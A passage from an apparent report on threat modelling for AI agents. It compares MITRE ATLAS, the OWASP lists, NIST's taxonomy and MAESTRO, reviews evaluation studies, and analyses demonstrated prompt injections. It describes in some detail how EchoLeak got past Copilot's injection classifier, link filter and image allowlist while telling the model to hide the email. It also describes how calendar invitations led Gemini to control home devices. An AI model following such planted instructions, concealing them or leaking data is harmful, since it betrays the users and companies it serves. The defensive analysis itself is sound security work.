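Each technique also has a maturity label, which shows the level of evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the lowest level, "feasible", as shown to work in a research or academic setting. The next level is "demonstrated", and the highest is "realized", which means real attackers have used the technique. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS, lists prompt injection as "realized". The sub-technique for hiding instructions in the responses of an agent's tool, which MITRE added in July 2026,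 is only "feasible". Case studies have a similar label, "exercise" or "incident", but it doesn't show how closely they resemble real crime.

The catalogue has grown quickly since agents became common. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. By July 2026 it had about 50% more techniques, and its case studies were numbered from 0 to 67. The September 2025 release included techniques that MITRE wrote with Zenity, an agent security company. Zenity describes attackers who prompt an agent to fetch data through its tools and then send it out through a tool with write access. Additions in 2026 include taking over a computer through an agent that runs on it, and building a good reputation for a harmless tool before releasing a malicious update.

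The growth partly reflects how many people are submitting entries, so it is not a reliable measure of rising danger. Some new entries are old attacks that also work on AI systems, such as the theft of session cookies (the data that keeps a user logged in to a website), which MITRE added in June 2026. ATT&CK's October 2026 release also added techniques focused on AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), so an analyst who consults only one of the two catalogues may miss relevant attacks.

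ATLAS is most useful for working out what an attacker might do next and which defences apply at each step. For the email assistant, one relevant mitigation is to restrict the agent's tools once untrusted data has entered the prompt. This is a looser version of the rule in Dongol's proof. MITRE suggests either blocking automatic tool use or asking the user to confirm it, depending on the action's consequences.

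### Ranked risks: the OWASP Top 10 lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for a list of the ten most serious risks in web applications. Its list for applications built on language models is now in its third version, which came out on 3 August 2026. OWASP (2026) describes it as a guide for developers, architects and security teams, with attack scenarios and mitigations for each risk. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten entries in order:

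1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (an agent that can do more than its job requires)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (requests that run up excessive use of computing power)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the numerical indexes that many systems use to find documents)
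10. Improper output handling (passing a model's output to other programs without checking it)

The categories overlap because some name an attacker's action (prompt injection), some a design fault (excessive agency), and some a result (disclosure). The attack on the email assistant, for example, is a prompt injection that succeeds because of excessive agency and ends in disclosure. A developer can therefore try to prevent it at three points, but the overlap makes it harder to count incidents by category.

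Cyber Security News reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents for the 2026 edition from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The project then ranked the risks, giving roughly 75% of the weight to a vote among practitioners and the rest to the incident data.

With these weights, a risk with no incidents can rank above the risk with the most. Suppose each risk had a score from 0 to 1 for votes and another for incidents. A risk with the highest vote and no incidents would get 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. A risk with the most incidents and half the maximum vote would get 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625.

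Something like this seems to have happened with prompt injection. It kept first place despite fairly few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The project's leaders acknowledged the disagreement. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Invicti, quotes the document's statement that the disagreements between vote and data "taught us more than the agreements did".

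Neither measure is clearly better. Practitioners may vote for a risk because it is new and much discussed. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in named products, so an injection against one company's own assistant may never appear in them. An owner should read first place as the considered opinion of many specialists, with some support from data, and not as a measure of how often the risk occurs.

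OWASP published its separate list for agents in December 2025 and credits it to more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. The first entry is agent goal hijack. The launch post (OWASP, 2025) gives the example of hidden prompts that turned office assistants into tools for stealing data, which is almost the same as the attack on the email assistant. OWASP presents the entries as a response to incidents, but there can't have been a long record to draw on. In the press release (OWASP, 2025), Tal Skverer of Astrix Security praises the speed of the work while noting that agents in production are still at an early stage.

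Both lists are for teams with limited time that want to know which risks to look at first in a typical application. The 2026 list also includes a design principle, which Cyber Security News summarises as building the surrounding application to contain the damage when somebody fools the model, rather than trying to build a model that nobody can fool. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave owners the same advice.

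### Classes of attack: the NIST taxonomy

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) is closest to the theory of threat models. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Biggio and Roli used the last three to describe an attacker.

ATLAS and NIST classify the poisoning of training data differently. ATLAS puts it under persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold, because a poisoned model continues to misbehave after the owner restarts the system or changes the passwords. NIST classifies it as a training-stage attack by someone who controls some of the data. ATLAS therefore helps an investigator find out how an intruder kept access, while NIST's terms help a designer work out who could carry out the attack.

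The taxonomy has six named authors, and its terms follow the research literature. An editorial board at NIST approved the current edition in March 2025. Outsiders can send comments, but the taxonomy isn't updated monthly like ATLAS. When NIST found an error in June 2025, it posted a note and left the correction for a future revision. The slow pace helps people who write standards, because the definitions they cite stay the same. It also means the edition predates most of the agent techniques in ATLAS.

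An analyst applying the taxonomy to the email assistant incident would record that the attacker controls content the system reads, needs no access to the model itself, and wants private data. Those facts could go straight into a threat model. The taxonomy is less useful for analyzing what happens after the model follows the attacker's instructions, when ordinary software fetches the record and sends the email.

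### Layers of a system: MAESTRO

MAESTRO stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced it on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, with the argument that older methods don't always cover the risks of agents. The original version has seven layers, which IriusRisk's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling*, a vendor's guide, names. Applied to the email assistant, they might look like this:

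- Foundation models: the language model from the outside supplier.
- Data operations: the mailbox and the customer records.
- Agent frameworks: the programs that assemble the prompt and carry out the model's requests.
- Deployment infrastructure: the servers and accounts on which everything runs.
- Evaluation and observability: the tests and logs that would show the assistant misbehaving.
- Security and compliance: access rules and legal duties, which apply to all the other layers.
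- Agent ecosystem: the staff, the people who write in, and any other agents the assistant deals with.

MAESTRO is partly a threat modelling method. The analyst sorts the system's components into layers, then looks for threats within each layer and threats that cross between layers. The reference guide *MAESTRO*, which draws on work by both the Alliance and OWASP, presents the method as a complement to OWASP's taxonomy of agent threats. Analysts can use MAESTRO's layers to decide where to look for the threats OWASP lists.

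The crossings between layers are probably the most valuable part. In the attack on the assistant, text from the agent ecosystem reaches the model through the agent framework, and the model's output then draws on data operations. Someone who reviewed each layer separately might find nothing wrong, since the mailbox is supposed to hold strangers' emails and the assistant is supposed to look up customers. A data flow diagram with trust boundaries would show the same crossings, so a team that already draws them carefully may gain less.

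The layers are based on a description of how agents work and are not ranked by incidents or votes. The Cloud Security Alliance has already revised that description in *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which it released in June for open peer review. The new version has ten layers in three domains, and governance, safety, monitoring and identity management now cut across the rest. The new emphasis on identity makes sense because agents act with real credentials. Older threat models that refer to layers by number now need a version label.

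IriusRisk, which sells threat modelling software, supports Huang's argument with a list of threats it says STRIDE and similar methods miss, including data poisoning and collusion between agents. The names of STRIDE's six classes don't mention these threats, but an analyst using the classes may still catch them. Poisoning is a kind of tampering, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* fits prompt injection into STRIDE by splitting a class in its audit of local agents. Trials are needed to show whether people find more threats with the new layers.

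### One attack under five labels

The table places the theft of the customer's record in each framework. For ATLAS, it uses the first and last steps of the attack.

| Framework | Label | What the label captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation | The order of the steps and the way the data got out | Why the assistant could both read records and email strangers |
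| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | Prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure | Weaknesses that a developer can fix | The order of events and who the attacker was |
| OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications | Agent goal hijack | A stranger's text replaced the staff member's task | How the text got in and what the stranger gained |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection against a generative model, to obtain private data | The attacker's access and goal | The tools that turned text into a theft |
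| MAESTRO, version 1 | A threat across the agent ecosystem, agent frameworks, foundation models and data operations | The parts of the system the attack passed through | What the attacker did in each part |

Some of these placements require judgement. ATLAS lists prompt injection under the execution tactic, which MITRE defines as running malicious code. A sentence in an email is not code in the usual sense, but the label fits by analogy because the sentence has the effect that code would have. Analysts could also disagree about the MAESTRO row, for example over whether the mailbox belongs with the company's data or the outside world.

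The ATLAS row has the most detail about how the data left. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes an attacker who gets an agent to put sensitive information into a tool's input as part of an action that looks legitimate. Examples include sending email, editing a document, updating a customer database and generating an image. An owner who had thought only about email could use that list to check the assistant's other tools, including its web browser.

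None of the labels includes the facts that determine how serious the event is, such as how many records the assistant can reach, whether a person approves outgoing mail, and whether the recipient was the customer concerned. The last of these determines whether there was an attack at all, since sending customers their own records is part of the assistant's job. The claim at the end of the previous section includes an exception for that case, which no general label could contain.

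### What a shared vocabulary makes possible

Common labels make reports comparable. If one company writes that a "malicious email confused our bot" and another that "untrusted content caused an agent to leak data", a reader can't tell whether they saw the same attack. If both cite the same ATLAS technique, anyone can find both reports and compare the defences. OWASP relied on such categories to count incidents, but about 14% of the reports had too little detail to sort.

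Labels also let people divide the work. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that imitate a prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and let the tester swap in different models. One team can write such a script for a technique while another writes a detector for it, without either studying the other's system. MITRE also lists the exfiltration technique in D3FEND, its companion catalogue of defences. OWASP (2026) links the risks on its new list to entries in ATLAS, NIST's work and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses, so a developer can start from the short list and follow the links to the detail. It helps that people downloaded the list more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours.

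ATLAS also makes gaps easier to see, because a security team can go through its tactics and mark those it has no defence against or no way to detect. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise". This is based on the consultancy's experience, not a measurement, but it fits with Shostack's observation that developers at Microsoft brainstormed better with some structure.

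However, checking a system against a framework can reveal only missing protections against threats the framework lists. The 2021 edition of ATLAS had no entry for an agent that leaks data through its own tools, so a team that checked its assistant against that edition might have concluded that the team had covered everything.

Labels can also change meaning between editions. ATLAS still cites LLM10 from OWASP's 2025 list, where it meant unbounded consumption. In the 2026 list, unbounded consumption is sixth and LLM10 is improper output handling, so the label is ambiguous without a year. ATLAS's own numbers don't indicate rank, so MITRE can add a technique without renumbering the others.

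### Which threats matter to a particular system

A framework's entries are the same for every reader, so they can't show owners which threats matter to their own system. ATLAS, for example, lists 101 techniques without ranking them. A company that rents its model can do little about poisoned training data beyond choosing the supplier carefully. A company whose assistant has no long-term memory can skip the techniques for corrupting an agent's memory.

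The OWASP lists rank risks for applications in general, so a team that simply works down one is using it as a checklist and may get the priorities wrong for its own system. Improper output handling comes last in the 2026 list, but it may deserve a place near the top for the email assistant, where a program turns the model's output directly into database look-ups and outgoing mail. Vector and embedding weaknesses rank higher, but they apply only if the assistant searches its documents with a vector index.

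The frameworks have modest stated aims. Vassilev and colleagues want to establish a common language for other standards and practice guides, and OWASP calls its agentic list a clear starting point.

MITRE's answer is the most detailed. In July 2026 it added a mitigation called AI red team, a group that attacks its own organisation's systems to test them. The group first draws the system, with its trust boundaries and data flows. It then writes a threat model that defines the attacker's objectives, access, knowledge, capabilities, resources and constraints. Next, it uses ATLAS to find relevant techniques and build them into possible attacks, which it ranks by likelihood and by how severely they would affect the system.

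ATLAS leaves the hardest part, estimating likelihood and severity, to the system's owner. It contains no estimates of likelihood. Its maturity labels come closest, but "realized" means only that somebody has used a technique somewhere, perhaps against a very different system. A technique labeled "feasible" could be easy to use against the owner's system. Severity depends on facts that only the owner knows, such as the number of customer records.

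The reply is less convincing for OWASP. Infosecurity Magazine describes the Top 10 lists as helping professionals prioritise, and a busy team will naturally read a numbered list as an order of work.

In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) write that security teams keep telling them that developers have put agents into production and the threat models haven't kept up. Leath and Huang don't think the cause is a lack of knowledge. If they are right, publishing more threat entries will not help much, and frameworks will be most useful where they make the analysis quicker.

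One test in MITRE's red team entry is to plant invented records in the system's data and try to extract them through prompts and tools. The previous section described this test for the email assistant, using an invented customer. An owner who had not thought of it could have found it in ATLAS, but would still have had to decide that customer records were the data to protect and that a stranger with an email account was the attacker to imitate.

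## Trials of frameworks and threat modelling methods

A threat modelling method should help a team find threats that it would otherwise miss. To test this, researchers would need a complete list of the system's threats, which nobody has for any real system. Most trials therefore score a team's work against a published list, so a good score can reflect little more than overlap between the method and the list.

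### Students using STRIDE

The most detailed measurements come from studies of ordinary software. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), 57 computer science students applied STRIDE to a system for publishing digital newspapers.

In the first two years, ten teams analysed a version with no security mechanisms. Teams spent an average of 25 hours each, about half of it writing up the results. Excluding the writing, they found 1.8 valid threats an hour. They overlooked 64% of the threats that applied, and 19% of the threats they reported were wrong. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with logins and access rules. They overlooked 69% of the threats that applied, and 24% of those they reported were wrong.

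Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 valid threats and overlooked 2, while another found 8 and overlooked 52. Teams that spent longer didn't reliably find more. The typical student rated each step as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers had the impression that students didn't realise how much they had missed.

The researchers counted overlooked threats against a list of about 60 entries from the catalogue in STRIDE's reference book that they judged applicable to the newspaper system. This count left out any threat not in the catalogue and gave full weight to entries that no attacker would bother with. The 64% therefore measures how thoroughly beginners worked through STRIDE's own catalogue, and only indirectly how exposed the system would have been.

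Some evidence also exists on the data flow diagrams that STRIDE starts from, but it is mixed. In *How dataflow diagrams impact software security analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people to analyse the security of applications. Correctness was 41% higher when they had a data flow diagram linked to the source code. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students a list of real and invented threats and asked them to tell which were real. A data flow diagram made no significant difference when the students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between the parts of a system.

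These results are compatible, since a diagram probably helps people who would otherwise have to read code but adds little for people who already have another good picture of the system. The students in the second experiment started from a finished list, so the experiment didn't test whether drawing a diagram helps a team think of threats. The invented threats were still a good idea, because they gave the researchers correct answers that didn't depend on a framework.

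### Three methods applied to a company's email system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of methods made for AI. In June 2025 they searched a database of research papers and got 337 results. Reading titles and abstracts left 137, and reading the full texts left 8. From these Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues chose three methods, preferring those designed for generative AI and already tried on a case:

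- The AI-as-a-Service framework sorts a system into data, model, environment and process, and has a list of threats based on STRIDE for each.
- ADMIn looks at attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool. It adds items such as prompts and pre-trained models to the data flow diagram, and takes threats from ATLAS and an OWASP catalogue.

The test case was the small company's system for processing customers' emails. According to the paper, three of the system's 10 processes use language models, but the analysis covers four processes and the data flowing in and out of them. The researchers applied each method themselves and matched the threats it produced to the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications. One category, vector and embedding weaknesses, did not apply. For each of the other nine, the table shows which methods found at least one threat.

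| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
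| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Total out of nine | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The worst result is that the AI-as-a-Service framework missed prompt injection in a system built to read emails from strangers. All three also missed supply chain risks, even though the company rents its models from Microsoft's cloud service. Some of the other gaps may matter less, because the study treats nine categories as relevant to the system but does not establish that the system has all nine weaknesses.

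Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods on seven aspects, including effort and how well each method revealed threats they would have missed. ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software, came first on all seven. One developer wrote about data leaking through cloud services: "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own".

These ratings are limited evidence because the developers had only read a report on the methods, not used them. The report included the OWASP coverage results, so the developers' opinions are not an independent check on those results. They also rated the AI-as-a-Service framework above ADMIn for identifying important threats, even though the framework had missed prompt injection, which they named among the most valuable findings overall. The researchers suggest that ADMIn scored lower because much of it concerns attacks on models, and this company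 doesn't build models. If so, the developers were judging how well each method fitted their own system, which the coverage score doesn't measure.

These results all come from one system at one company. The study also didn't compare the AI methods with plain STRIDE or with developers working unaided, so it can't show how much those methods add.

### What a coverage score measures

A team could get nine out of nine on this test without any method, by copying out the OWASP list. Unlike that list, a threat model should show which process a stranger's email reaches, what that process can do, and which threat the company should deal with first, but a coverage score doesn't measure these things. It also doesn't count threats outside the list, such as evasion, which the AI-as-a-Service framework includes but which has no OWASP category of its own.

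Coverage scores are still useful for finding blind spots. Someone using any of the three methods now knows to ask separately about suppliers and the model's permissions. The scores are much less useful for ranking methods, and the difference between three and four categories here depends on a single row.

Researchers have also compared the frameworks with each other. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, checked 52 ATLAS case studies against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications. They found substantial but uneven agreement, with three kinds of gap:

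- Some OWASP categories rarely appear in ATLAS.
- Some weaknesses are specific to one modality, meaning a type of input or output such as text or images.
- OWASP does not capture attackers' preparations.

The purposes of the two frameworks explain the last gap, since a developer can't stop attackers from buying photographs, as they did in the Shanghai tax fraud. The first gap is harder to interpret. A category with few case studies may be rare in practice, or companies may not notice or report it. Either way, an owner who uses only one framework will miss things that are in the other.

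*Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2025) proposes layered defences for agents and validates them by matching each ATLAS tactic to the layers that should counter it. The paper calls this a preliminary exercise. This kind of comparison can reveal a tactic that no layer covers, but it does not test whether the defences work against an attack.

Frameworks can also show which areas research has covered. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) placed 116 papers on a grid of seven layers of an agent system, from the model itself up to governance, and four time scales, from attacks that work at once to attacks that build up over many sessions. A paper could go in more than one cell, and there were 144 placements. Only 9 of them (6.3%) were in the 6 cells, out of 28, that combine the top three layers with the two slowest time scales. An even spread would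 have put about 31 there.

Nobody should expect an even spread of papers, and the count depends on how they were sorted. One person did all the sorting, and no one else checked it. Papers that were hard to place went to the lower layer and the faster time scale, which moved them out of the area that Chu calls under-studied. The search also left out most hackers' conference talks and companies' security advisories. On the other hand, Chu included 26 recent papers because they addressed thinly covered areas, and the share stayed below 9% when Chu varied the assumptions.

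The gap is therefore probably real for academic papers. Chu also argues that the gap contains the most severe threats, but the number of papers in a cell doesn't measure severity. More practically, none of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks on the two slowest time scales. In one such attack, a document corrupts an agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated task weeks later.

### Checking predictions by attacking the system

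Some researchers have tested a threat model by carrying out the attacks it predicts. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) adapted STRIDE's six classes to AI. For example, tampering becomes poisoning data or models, and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing a model's safety training. They tried the method on a test chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails.

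The analysis identified indirect prompt injection through the emails as a serious threat. The researchers then wrote 50 attack prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each three times. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time. The success rate fell to 15% after the researchers stripped formatting code from retrieved documents and put markers around the emails to separate them from instructions.

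The drop is large, but it is evidence about the two defences, not the method that led to them. Prompt injection was already at the top of the OWASP list that the STRIDE-AI tool uses. A team with only that list might well have chosen the same defences, and the study did not include such a team for comparison.

The 15% figure may also be too low for a real attacker, because the researchers did not try adaptive attacks, which Carlini and colleagues regard as essential. A smaller problem is that each category has 30 results, from ten prompts run three times, but the reported rates include 85%, 75% and 15%, which no whole number of successes out of 30 can produce. The researchers may have rounded to the nearest five points, but the paper doesn't say so.

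Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, built an agent that monitors a computer network, used MAESTRO to list threats to it, and carried out two of them. In one, they replayed network traffic to overload the agent. In the other, they altered the log file that it used as memory. Both attacks slowed the agent down or increased its workload.

The experiment confirms that the threats were real, but it does not show that MAESTRO was needed to find them. The two attacks are a denial of service and tampering with a data store, and an analyst using STRIDE would ask about both, although the paper argues that STRIDE cannot deal with agents like this one.

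The strongest study of this type concerns the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's scheme for letting shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The protocol uses a digitally signed record called a mandate to authorise each purchase. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used MAESTRO to list 48 threats and determine which applied to each of five system setups. They rated eight as high risk in at least one setup. No complete public deployment existed, so they built a test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

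Their main finding shows what a threat model can add to a checklist. The signature protects a mandate from changes after signing, but an attacker can manipulate the product listings or messages that the agent reads beforehand. The agent then produces a validly signed mandate for something the user didn't want. An owner with a checklist could truthfully tick "all payments carry a valid signature" during such an attack. To find the problem, somebody has to follow the data through the system and ask who could influence it before the mandate is signed.

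The demonstrations show that the eight threats are real, but not that the list of 48 is complete. The researchers used their own risk scores to choose which threats to demonstrate.

### Threat models written by language models

Threat modelling is slow and needs scarce experts, so researchers are trying to automate it with language models. They have built tools faster than they have gathered evidence that the tools work.

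In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) add a seventh class to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents. In their system, several models read a diagram and list threats, and another model combines the lists. They trained the diagram-reading models on about 1,200 artificially generated examples. They evaluated these models by plotting their errors during training and showing sample outputs from before and after it. After training, one model reported three threats in a diagram where it had previously reported one.

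The paper calls the system accurate but does not count correct, mistaken or missed threats, and a longer list of threats is not necessarily a better one. It also notes signs of overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely to do as well on new ones. Aviv and colleagues found no public materials for rerunning ASTRIDE on their payment system.

ThreMoLIA is at an earlier stage. Jedrzejewski and colleagues describe a tool that would use a company's design documents and earlier threat models to keep a threat model up to date. In their only trial, they gave ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo a description of a simple application. It returned questions about whether to analyse the whole system or one part, and which framework to follow. The researchers found this encouraging, but the trial did not measure quality, and current models are far more capable. Their plan is more valuable than the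 trial, because they intend to build a benchmark and then compare the tool with the methods their industrial partner already uses.

Two later studies do report scores. Aviv and colleagues compared their 48 threats with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to apply STRIDE. The tool found 32 of them fully or in part. That seems respectable for an automatic tool, but a language model judged the matches, and "in part" could include some vague answers.

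In *ThreatForest*, a paper from Amazon, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) had a group of agents read the source code of seven applications and produce attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into steps. For a typical application, the agents listed 12 threats and 240 steps. A panel made up mostly of language models scored the threats, trees and suggested defences at 0.63 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

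The system also labelled each step with a known technique from a catalogue such as ATT&CK. The panel judged only 29% of these labels defensible, compared with 63% when the researchers asked the same language model to do the whole job at once. The researchers attribute the lower score to a small component that matched steps to techniques by similarity of wording. Until such tools improve, readers should check the labels before using them to look up defences, because a wrong label leads to the wrong advice.

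Both studies are weakened by their use of language models as markers. These may overlook the same threats as the models they are marking, and Leo and colleagues cite evidence that they tend to be lenient. Leo and colleagues tried to correct for this leniency with a second check that could only lower scores. Tests on people would also help. After a pilot with 41 students, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) published a plan, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, for an experiment on whether advice from a language model helps practitioners tell real threats from false ones.

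### Counting attacks prevented

None of these AI studies counts attacks prevented on a system in real use, but *The Battle for New York* (2018), a study of ordinary computer systems, does. For the study, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 people at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. The staff had previously relied mainly on commercial security products and compliance with standards.

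The method came from military planning. Each person identified the asset their work most depended on, what that asset needed to function, what could disrupt it, and who or what might do so. They then wrote a defence plan. Training took two hours, including an individual session in which people took 37 minutes on average to produce a plan. They proposed 147 measures in total and judged 64% of them to be new or improvements on existing defences.

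Over the next 120 days, the researchers examined logs and incident reports for three of the measures that the city had adopted:

- The staff installed 1,331 new sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring. The sensors detected 541 intrusion attempts, which staff verified and dealt with.
- They required a second login step for 80 accounts. It stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges.
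- They invited outside researchers to look for flaws for 24 hours. The researchers found three in a public web server, which the city then fixed.

This is much closer to what an owner wants to know than a coverage score. But the study has no comparison group, and the count of intrusions depends heavily on the sensors. Anyone who put 1,331 sensors on unmonitored computers would probably have detected some attacks, whatever their reason for installing them.

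The measures were also fairly ordinary. A second login step is on many checklists, and Stevens and colleagues point out that the city lacked it in these places despite complying with the applicable standards. Threat modelling may reveal weaknesses that checklists miss. Alternatively, thinking about attackers may have given the staff a reason to apply familiar advice to the right accounts. The second explanation seems to fit the details better, since the staff did not need a new kind of defence to stop any of these attacks.

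A similar study of AI systems would be difficult. Companies would have to notice the attacks, but an assistant that has obeyed a hidden instruction may leave logs that look like normal work. Successful attacks may also be too rare to compare. If 5% of companies with an email assistant suffered one each year and threat modelling halved that rate, a trial would need about 900 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

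A small experiment could test the value of a threat model directly. Researchers could give several teams identical copies of an assistant. Some teams would secure their copy with a checklist and others with a threat modelling method, and the same skilled attackers would then try to break into every copy. Counting successful attacks would be fairer than counting the categories each team covered, because a team could not improve its score by copying out a list.

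## Public demonstrations of attacks as case reports

Until somebody runs an experiment like that, much of what owners know about attacks on AI systems comes from demonstrations. A demonstration is like a doctor's case report of one patient's reaction to a drug. The report proves that the reaction can happen, but it doesn't show how common the reaction is, because the patient may have been unusual. Similarly, a demonstration holds only for the conditions the researchers set up, and it gives little information about how often the attack works, what it costs, or whether a criminal would bother.

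### A form for reading a demonstration

Seven questions bring out most of what an owner needs:

- Attacker's access: what could the attacker see, send or change at the start?
- Path: which parts of the system did the attacker's text or data pass through, and in what order?
- Boundary crossed: where did something from a less trusted party gain the authority of a more trusted one?
- Harm: what did the researchers actually obtain or cause, leaving aside what they think would be possible?
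- Victim's actions: what did the user have to do, and did the attack depend on a setting?
- Tries: how many attempts did the researchers make, and how many worked?
- Vendor's response: did the vendor confirm the flaw, and what did it change?

An owner can compare the attack's access, path and boundary with their own data flow diagram. If the diagram has no such path, the attack doesn't apply as described. When published accounts are vague, it is usually about the harm and the number of tries.

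### The first indirect prompt injections

In early 2023, researchers generally assumed that a chatbot's attacker was the person typing into it, perhaps to get around its content rules. In a paper published that February, Greshake and colleagues examined what would happen if someone else wrote part of what the model reads.

The attacker in the paper has no access to the model or the victim's account, and only places text where the model is likely to fetch it. For example, Microsoft's Edge browser had a sidebar in which Bing Chat could read the open web page, and instructions on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. The victim only had to open the attacker's page and use the sidebar.

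The researchers also attacked code-completion tools and some applications they had built on GPT-4. These applications are weaker evidence because the researchers chose the tools and instructions, but they let the researchers study kinds of assistant that hardly existed yet. The paper gives examples of successful attacks but no success rates.

The paper's lasting effect was a new assumption about the attacker, and both ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy now have a label for indirect prompt injection. The researchers also sorted threats by what the attacker gains, such as stolen data or a disabled service, hoping these categories would outlast particular techniques, and so far they have. They expected attackers to steal data by emailing an assistant, and to make injections persist between conversations by getting the model to copy them into its memory. Other teams demonstrated the data theft in 2025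 and the memory attack in 2026, the latter on assistants that read email.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending one email, an attack they named EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack in enough detail to fill in most of the form.

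| Question | EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Can email an employee, but cannot use Copilot or see the company's files |
| Path | Copilot retrieves the email while answering a question. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains private data. The employee's program loads the image, which sends the address to the attacker |
| Boundary crossed | An outsider's text joins internal files in one prompt |
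| Harm | Researchers extracted data in tests. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack on customers |
| Victim's actions | Asks Copilot an ordinary question, without opening the email or clicking on anything |
| Tries | Not given |
| Vendor's response | Microsoft fixed its servers in May 2025, and the details came out in June |

The attack got past three safeguards. A classifier for catching injections missed the email because it was worded like a request to a person. A filter removed links to outside sites but missed those written in a less common format. Copilot's window loaded images only from approved addresses, but one belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch other web pages on request. The email also told the model not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

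If any of the three had held, this version of the attack would have failed or needed a click. The individual weaknesses weren't new, though. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison describes leaks through images as an attack seen "in dozens of previous systems", and warns that a list of approved addresses may include places where an attacker can set up a page.

The attack on Copilot worked even though Copilot could not send email on its own, so removing the email assistant's ability to send mail would not prevent every leak. Its owner also needs to check what the window showing its answers loads automatically. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. In that attack, the request carrying the stolen data came from the provider's servers, so it might never appear in the customer's logs.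 An owner who ran the test with an invented customer and watched only the company's own traffic could wrongly conclude that the assistant had passed.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from an AI product in use. That description is a little strong, since only researchers are known to have used the attack. Reddy and Gujral also assume that the attacker's email reaches the inbox, which is plausible for a plain-text message with no attachment.

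According to their account, Microsoft now strips that type of link and embedded images from outside content. These changes block those routes for leaking data, but a model could still follow the instructions in a similar email. Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep outside emails out of Copilot's material in some contexts. This restores the boundary, but Copilot's answers then can't draw on relevant messages from outside.

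### Calendar invitations sent to Gemini users

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked three versions of Google's Gemini assistant. They assume an attacker who has ordinary computer skills and knows the victim's email address. In most of the attacks, the attacker sends a meeting invitation with instructions in its title, which Gemini reads when the victim asks about the week's meetings. In some, Gemini follows the instructions only after the victim thanks it, and then opens the windows of the victim's flat, switches on the boiler or starts a Zoom call that films the victim.

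Gemini's central model hands tasks to smaller agents for the calendar, home appliances and so on. Google had tried to prevent this kind of attack by stopping these agents from starting one another or sharing their working material. However, the calendar agent's output went back to the central model, which could start any of them. A check that covered only the moment when Gemini read the invitation would also miss an action delayed until a later "thanks", which is a good reason for the monitor in Dongol's proof to withdraw tools permanently.

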